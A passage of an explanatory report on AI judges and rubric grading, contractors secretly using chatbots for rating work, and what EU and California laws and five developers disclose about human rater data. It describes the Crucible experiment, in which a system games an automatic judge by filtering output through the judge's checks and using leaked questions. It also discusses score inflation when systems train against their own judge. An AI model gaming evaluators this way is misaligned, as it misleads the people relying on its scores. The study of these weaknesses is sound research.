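Among the top five systems after re-sorting, τ was −0.40, meaning the two sets of labels gave opposite orders for seven of the ten pairs. Some of the decline probably occurred because re-sorting made the systems more alike and therefore harder to rank. But this can't explain the inflated scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

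The human assessors judged the re-sorted results to be better, so UMBRELA was useful as part of a search engine. But a search engine that used UMBRELA to re-sort its results could no longer be tested well with UMBRELA.

The same problem could affect Bing. Thomas and colleagues retrained parts of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels and reported about six months' worth of improvement in a single step. They don't say whether they measured this with searchers' judgements or with the model's labels. If they used the model's labels, some of the gain may not be real. They recognised the risk of over-fitting to the model but believed it wasn't yet a problem.

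*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument from ranked results to written reports. The tests used 19 requests for reports, each with a list of questions that a good report should answer. People wrote the questions without help from a language model. An automatic judge checked how many of the questions each report answered and whether its citations supported its claims.

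The researchers built a report-writing system called Crucible to look for weaknesses in this judge. One version ran each candidate sentence through the judge's own checks and discarded any sentence that failed. Another version received the exact list of questions. Crucible could get near-perfect scores when parts of the test had leaked or were predictable.

Developers could gain this kind of advantage without cheating, because language models are good at guessing what people will ask. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible independently came up with one of the hidden questions, about how much a court ordered Bayer, Roundup's maker, to pay Dewayne Johnson. The questions are easier to guess if a model drafts them and people only edit them, as happened in part of TREC's 2025 evaluation. Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts and questions secret and using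 several evaluation methods.

### Written principles and rubrics for chatbots

Chatbot developers use model judges to train their systems as well as to test them. In 2022 Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a language model chooses which of two answers better follows a written principle, such as avoiding harm. These choices help train a reward model, replacing human comparisons about harm.

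Many developers now use rubrics, which can be written for a single question. For the earlier question about refreezing chicken, a rubric might give five points for saying that refreezing is safe, three for adding that the chicken must have stayed in the fridge, and one for mentioning the loss of texture.

The person who wrote this rubric made the warning about the fridge worth three times as much as the remark about texture. Without a rubric, a rater would weigh these points again for every answer. But if the writer forgets something, every score will leave it out. This rubric has no penalty for dangerous advice, so an answer could get full marks even if it falsely added that chicken is safe as long as it smells fine.

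Reinforcement learning on rubrics has the circularity that worries Clarke and Dietz, because it trains the chatbot to write answers that the judge grades highly. A developer therefore needs a different judge to find out whether the answers really improved, as the earlier experiments with a weak rubric grader showed.

People still do much of the work that determines which answers a model judge scores highly, such as writing rubrics and reference answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes a competition to predict which language models can answer a given question. The organisers had planned for assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to label the models' answers. Instead, the institute supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 test questions, and GPT-5 compared every model's response with them. This saves a lot of labour,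 but one mistake in a reference answer could affect every model's grade.

People also supply the examples that calibrate a model judge. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) covers systems that help readers decide whether to trust a news story, partly by suggesting questions to ask about it. Assessors wrote the questions they considered important. The model judge decides whether a system's question matches one of these, using the assessors' instructions and 40 labeled example questions. DeepSeek's rubric-based training also drew on a small number of human annotations.

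Finally, people audit the model's labels. At Bing, trained assessors relabelled a sample of the model's recent work every week, and a team of specialists investigated any change in the pattern of disagreement. Large changes were rare, and the specialists agreed with the model as often as with the assessors. Such an audit can't catch mistakes that the model and the assessors both make, such as trusting a confident tone. Microsoft needs the judgements of real searchers to catch those, and it had to keep making its set of those judgements harder as its labellers improved.

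Google is also investing in automatic raters. Contractors at GlobalLogic reportedly helped train one for chatbot answers. In January 2026 Google advertised for an engineer to "develop custom autoraters and improve existing ones" for its AI-generated search answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hiring AI Answers & Search Quality Software Engineer* (2026). The job also included fine-tuning the models that generate those answers. A team that builds both an automatic rater and the system it rates needs some independent human ratings to tell whether the two have the same faults.

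### Contractors who secretly use AI

Some ratings that developers buy as human judgements come from chatbots. Vendors working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using chatbots to produce ratings, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people.

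Two of the three contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Someone who admitted using AI said they had found no joy in the job and wanted "a little boost". They shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of Cox's sources, told him that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so. These accounts show that some people hired for this work use AI, but not how common it is.

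The work includes Project Lily, in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, including for whether they are too sycophantic. A contractor who gives this task to a chatbot may be relying on a model that is itself sycophantic.

A contractor's undeclared use of AI is worse for a developer than using an automatic rater openly. Microsoft knew which model and prompt produced each label, and it had tested them against searchers' judgements. A contractor may paste the task into any chatbot with any prompt, and Microsoft found in its tests that a prompt's wording can matter a lot. The developer also pays human rates for a rating it could have bought for less than a cent.

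The usual quality checks can make the data look better than it is. Suppose two careful raters agree on 73% of items, as InstructGPT's contractors roughly did. Now suppose half of the raters secretly use the same chatbot, which always gives the same answer to the same item. In a quarter of the pairs, both raters use it and always agree. If all other pairs still agree 73% of the time, overall agreement rises:

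0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 73% = 80%

Filters based on agreement would then favour the chatbot's ratings. If three of five raters had used the same chatbot and got identical ratings, a filter like NVIDIA's, which kept the three most similar ratings, would have discarded the two human ones.

Covert ratings can also mislead a developer that is choosing an automatic rater. Suppose rater A matches real human judgements 73% of the time and the contractors' chatbot 75% of the time. Rater B matches people only 70% of the time, but it runs on the same model as the chatbot and matches it 95% of the time. If a fifth of the "human" test set secretly came from the chatbot, the results would be:

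- Rater A: 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 75% = 73.4%
- Rater B: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%

The developer would choose B, even though A is better at predicting what people think. B could then produce millions of ratings.

If the developer trains a reward model on covert chatbot ratings, the reward model can learn the chatbot's preferences, perhaps for long answers or its own style. No public evidence shows how much this has affected OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that Cox's report doesn't prove that these models have undergone model collapse, the decline that can follow training on AI-generated text.

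Careless human ratings do damage in a different way, by weakening the training signal. Another contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. If 5% of all raters chose at random, the correct answer's share would fall to 88%, and if they always picked the wrong answer, it would fall to 85.5%. These raters are easier to find, though, because they often disagree with everyone else.

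Finding covert AI use is harder. The documents Cox obtained told reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to look at the overall pattern of a contractor's work. Warning signs include repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and unusually fast work. The documents also told reviewers not to explain to contractors why they were suspected, since this would help people hide their AI use. This secrecy makes it harder for an honest contractor with a formulaic style to contest an accusation.

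Most of these signs appear only in written work. Choosing between two answers produces no text to check, so a contractor who uses a chatbot to choose and waits a few minutes before clicking may leave no trace. Test questions with known answers may not help either, because the chatbot may get them right.

Dismissing a contractor doesn't remove the ratings they have already submitted. The developer can withdraw those ratings and pay someone else to judge the same items only if it stored each rating with an identifier for the rater.

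## What developers and disclosure laws say about rater data

A developer needs to know who gave each rating in case it has to withdraw someone's work. An outsider trying to understand how a chatbot was trained needs less detail, such as how many ratings the developer bought and whether the same people trained and tested the model. Some developers used to publish figures like these. European law now requires developers to publish some information about human-labelled training data, but not how much they used or what they paid the labellers.

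Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 is an example of detailed disclosure. It reports 1,418,091 preference comparisons, collected in 14 batches that ranged from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. More than half came from the last four batches. Meta kept collecting comparisons on newer versions of the model, so readers can tell that the reward model learned mostly from the later versions' answers. The paper also describes the tests people had to pass to become raters.

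A year later, in its paper on Llama 3, Meta reported the percentage of comparisons in each category but not the total number. General conversation in English, for example, made up about 82%.

### What European law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU to publish a summary of the content it used for training, even if the model is open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the summary.

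The form covers every stage of training, including the later stages that use raters' judgements. Examples in Section 2.6, "Other sources of data", include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and human-generated data used in reinforcement learning. A developer that trained its model on contractors' comparisons therefore has to disclose them publicly, but only in a "narrative description". The form has no questions about the number of ratings, the vendors, the raters' countries or their pay.

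Suppose a developer buys 300,000 ratings and uses 200,000 to train a reward model, 60,000 to train an automatic rater that scores the chatbot during reinforcement learning, and 40,000 to test the finished chatbot. The ratings used to train the reward model belong in section 2.6 of the summary. The test ratings don't have to appear anywhere, because the summary covers only training.

It is harder to tell which section covers the other 60,000. The automatic rater's own judgements belong in section 2.5, which covers AI-generated data, including AI feedback. There the developer need only describe the automatic rater's training data in general terms, and only if someone needs the information to exercise their legal rights. The developer might decide that nobody does, and so not mention the people whose judgements the automatic rater learned to copy.

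Developers do report data size on the form, but the ranges are so broad that they reveal almost nothing about ratings. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes for all sources together, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 averaged about 800 tokens each and totaled 1.1 billion tokens. That is about 0.01% of 10 trillion, so a developer could buy a hundred times as many comparisons and still tick the same box.

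Article 53 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must cover training, testing and validation data, including where the data came from, how the developer selected it and the number of data points. Annex XI doesn't mention labelling, although Annex IV, a similar list for high-risk AI systems, does. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap with a form where developers describe the methods and resources they used to annotate their data. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta has not.

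Companies that build products on a general-purpose model are entitled to a shorter version of the documentation that omits the number of data points. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either version unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

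### What five developers disclose

The following comparison uses documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek issued between April and September 2026. Models released since then include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

OpenAI is the vaguest of the four American companies about whether it trains on ratings. It writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), under "Other sources of data", that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" to improve its models on many tasks. In its one example, experienced professionals created data that represents real office work. Such data could include ratings, but it could just as well mean written answers or expert-built tasks like those NVIDIA has tested. The summary does not mention contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, like those who spoke to Cox.

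Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text, but Anthropic doesn't say whose preferences they were. They could have come from paid workers, from users who clicked a thumbs-up button or from another AI model, a source of feedback Anthropic has used since 2022. Under "Other sources of data", the section of the Commission's form that covers commissioned labels, Anthropic mentions only physical texts it acquired.

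Anthropic has been clearer in its system cards, the longer documents it publishes with each model. The policy-tracking website ConductAtlas reproduces a passage from the card for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, in which Anthropic says that workers from data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow the wellness standards in its procurement contracts. The passage doesn't give a wage or include the standards.

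Google acknowledges training on human preferences in a single phrase. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, says that later training used instruction data, reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* contains almost the same sentence. Google also says that some of its data comes "directly from its workforce", but it isn't clear whether that includes GlobalLogic's raters, who work for a vendor.

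Meta's answers in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark are hard to reconcile. The company answers "No" when asked whether it used any other sources of data, the category that includes commissioned labels. But it also says that "external vendor networks and Meta personnel" curated and enriched the training data, and that ratings were among its curation methods.

Meta may have answered "No" because it put the vendors' work in a different category. The form's instructions are to list each dataset only once, and Meta repeats the phrase about vendors in its section on private data from third parties. But the Commission names commissioned labels as an example of "other sources", so if Meta trained on any, "No" is misleading. The ratings could also have been scores for the quality of web pages or photographs rather than a chatbot's answers.

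DeepSeek (2026), an open-weight developer, describes the training of DeepSeek V4 in a short technical document. Its research team produces question-and-answer pairs by hand or automatically, and a small portion may be based on what users type. The document doesn't mention preference comparisons or outside raters, but in the longer report, *DeepSeek-V4*, the company says it used a small number of human annotations with its rubrics.

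The table shows how fully these documents cover five basic questions. "Not stated" means only that the answer isn't in the documents above or on Meta's general web page about its training data, described below in the discussion of California's law. A company may say more in another document. The European form doesn't cover evaluation.

| Developer and model | Human ratings used in training? | Human ratings used in evaluation? | Separate raters for each? | Number of ratings | Who gave them, and conditions |
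|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated (vendors and professionals "create data") |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | Yes, workers select preferred answers | Yes, for safety | Not stated | Not stated | Workers from data platforms; fair pay promised, no amount |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Yes, human-preference data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated (some data from its "workforce") |
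| Meta, Muse Spark | Possibly, as labels | Possibly, as labels | Not stated | Not stated | Vendor networks and staff enriched data; conditions not stated |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek V4 | Some human annotation; preference ratings not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Research team made question-answer pairs; conditions not stated |

None of the five discloses whether the raters who help train a model also test it, although OpenAI did so for InstructGPT in 2022.

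Google has also become less specific about working conditions. In *Gemini*, its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google said that all its data enrichment workers earned at least a local living wage. It doesn't repeat this in its 2026 summary.

### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer purchased or licensed them, and the number of data points, which can be given as a general range. For labeled datasets, it must also describe the types of labels.

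Preference comparisons are a type of label, so a developer that trains on them should mention them. The law doesn't require the developer to say that contractors supplied the labels, although a vendor that sold the developer a dataset of ratings might count as a source. The law also doesn't require developers to disclose raters' pay or working conditions.

The California law defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer, which makes it broader than the European form in this respect. The 40,000 ratings that the imaginary developer used to test its finished chatbot arguably fall under this definition, although they would not have to appear in the European summary. The developer could object that it collected those ratings after training and never fed them to the model.

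Meta's undated web page on its training data closely follows the California law's list of topics but doesn't name the law. Meta writes that any labels in its data might show things like sentiment, safety or "human ratings", and that it sometimes applies labels for training and evaluating models. Its European summary discloses less about ratings. The page probably mentions "human ratings" because of the California rule about types of labels.

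The page also shows that a developer can answer each question with little detail. Meta answers the question about how many data points it used by saying that its models generally train on trillions of tokens. It uses the word "might" in the sentence about labels, so readers can't tell from that sentence whether any particular model learned from human ratings.

### More summaries, fewer details

More developers now publish something about their training data than a year ago. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has been collecting the European summaries. Earlier in 2026 it could find summaries from only four developers, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. When enforcement began in August, the lab had assessed 39 summaries and was still looking for 20 more, it reported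 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries by December.

Some summaries were late. A developer must publish its summary by the day it puts the model on the European market, but Google dated the first version of its Gemini 3 Pro summary 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the model launched. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but don't appear to have one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

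The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, with a method described by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The five developers in the table did poorly:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |
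| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

These grades cover the whole summary, including web crawling and copyright, so they don't measure openness about raters. *Muse Spark*, AI Accountability Lab's breakdown for Meta, comes closer because it scores the part on synthetic and other data separately. Six of Meta's seven scores in that part were 20 or lower out of 100.

Some developers have published better summaries under the same rules. The summaries for two small models from the French company Pleias received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the one for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus received an A and an A+. NVIDIA, which has published whole datasets of ratings, received a B and a C+ for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models.

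Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on a wide range of disclosures. Seven of the 100 indicators in its first edition, in 2023, were about data labour. They covered whether a developer used human labour, who employed the workers, where they lived, what they earned, what instructions they received, how they were protected and which outside companies were involved. The ten developers assessed earned an average of 17% of the points for data labour.

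The December 2025 edition still has three indicators on the subject, covering the sources of new human-generated data, the instructions for producing it, and the treatment of the workers. Pay, location and labour protections were scored separately before and now share one point. A developer that says nothing about its raters now loses three points out of 100 instead of seven, so the overall scores are less useful for tracking this kind of disclosure over time.

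In the index's December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google a point for naming its web crawlers and explaining how publishers can opt out, but none for explaining how it acquires data in general. Website owners need a crawler's name to block it. Raters have no comparable use for a summary, and the Commission doesn't mention them among the people it hopes the summaries will help, such as copyright holders, people whose personal data was used, researchers and consumers.

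More developers now disclose something about rater data, but the largest ones disclose less about ratings than they once did. OpenAI described InstructGPT's contractors in detail in 2022, but now gives one sentence about vendors who create data. Meta used to report totals for 14 batches of ratings and now refers only to "external vendor networks".

The comparison is slightly unfair because the older figures come from research papers, while the newer ones come mostly from forms written to meet a regulator's requirements. But the Commission invites developers to add details beyond the minimum in every section, and OpenAI left the comment space under "Other sources of data" empty.

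A count of comparisons would also be less informative now than in 2023. If DeepSeek published only the small number of human annotations behind its rubrics, readers could easily underestimate how much those annotators influenced the model. Developers would also need to explain how they used the ratings.

### What trade secrecy can justify

None of the five developers explains why it left these facts out. Developers' most common argument against disclosure rules in general is that they would expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument in December 2025, when it sued to block AB 2013.

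The Commission accepted part of this argument. It decided to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models" and doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources. Some information about raters deserves the same protection. Raters' full instructions may show how a company wants its chatbot to behave in thousands of difficult cases, and a competitor could copy them. The same is true of rubrics, the prompts that raters see and the rules for discarding doubtful ratings.

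An exact count is less valuable, but a competitor could still use it to estimate the company's spending. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per rating, 1.4 million comparisons would cost at least $1.4 million. A breakdown by subject would also show where the company was investing. A range such as "one to ten million comparisons" would reveal much less, and the Commission already uses ranges for the total amount of data.

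The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the bare fact that a company trains on human ratings. Competitors already assume it, and Google and Anthropic have confirmed it. The argument is also much weaker for whether the company uses separate raters for testing, because disclosing this would help readers interpret its test results but would hardly help a competitor build a better chatbot.

NVIDIA's openness is only limited evidence that other companies could safely share their data. NVIDIA sells the chips that others use to train models, so it can profit when they use its data. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models themselves, so they have more to lose by sharing theirs.

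Developers can also give sensitive information to the AI Office without publishing it, and the AI Act requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential. An official could check an exact count or read the instructions even if the public saw only a range. This doesn't help the researchers and raters who can't see the documents, but it removes the main objection to keeping proper records.

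### Gaming and vendor confidentiality

Disclosure could also make cheating easier. A website owner who knows what search raters reward can add an impressive author biography without improving the article. Yet Google publishes its whole handbook for search raters, so the risk evidently doesn't rule out publishing general standards.

The risk of cheating is greater when a developer discloses the contents of a test, as experiments by Dietz and colleagues showed. Developers have good reason to keep their test prompts, answer keys and hidden checks on raters private. But knowing that 300 people gave the ratings, or that they earned $20 an hour, would not help anyone cheat.

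Confidentiality agreements with vendors may also limit what developers can disclose. A vendor may not want competitors to know its prices or clients, and individual raters are entitled to privacy. In a group as small as InstructGPT's, even a breakdown by age and nationality could identify someone. These are good reasons to withhold names, contract prices and statistics about very small groups.

These reasons don't justify withholding everything about pay and conditions. Without naming a vendor, a company could publish raters' lowest hourly wage, the main countries where they work and whether they are paid while waiting for tasks. Before signing a vendor contract, it could also negotiate permission to publish these facts. OpenAI went further in 2022 and named Scale AI and Upwork.

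Researchers and workers have had to collect some of the missing information themselves. The CWA's survey covered pay and unpaid waiting time, but nobody can match its figures to a particular developer, so they can't be used to check Anthropic's promise of fair pay. Anthropic could make the promise easier to check by publishing the standards in its procurement contracts, with the vendors' names and prices removed.

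Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab found that some developers used their summaries to advertise their good intentions instead of answering the questions. The researchers also had trouble working out which models a summary covered. Open Future wrote in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the short descriptions OpenAI, Google and Mistral published before the current summaries did "not remotely resemble" the level of detail in the Commission's form.

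Information about raters is missing partly because the Commission's form doesn't require it. A developer can comply fully with section 2.6 by writing that it commissioned human comparisons for reinforcement learning, and that sentence would be clearer than OpenAI's. The Commission would have to add questions to learn the number of ratings, the raters' pay or whether the same people tested the model.
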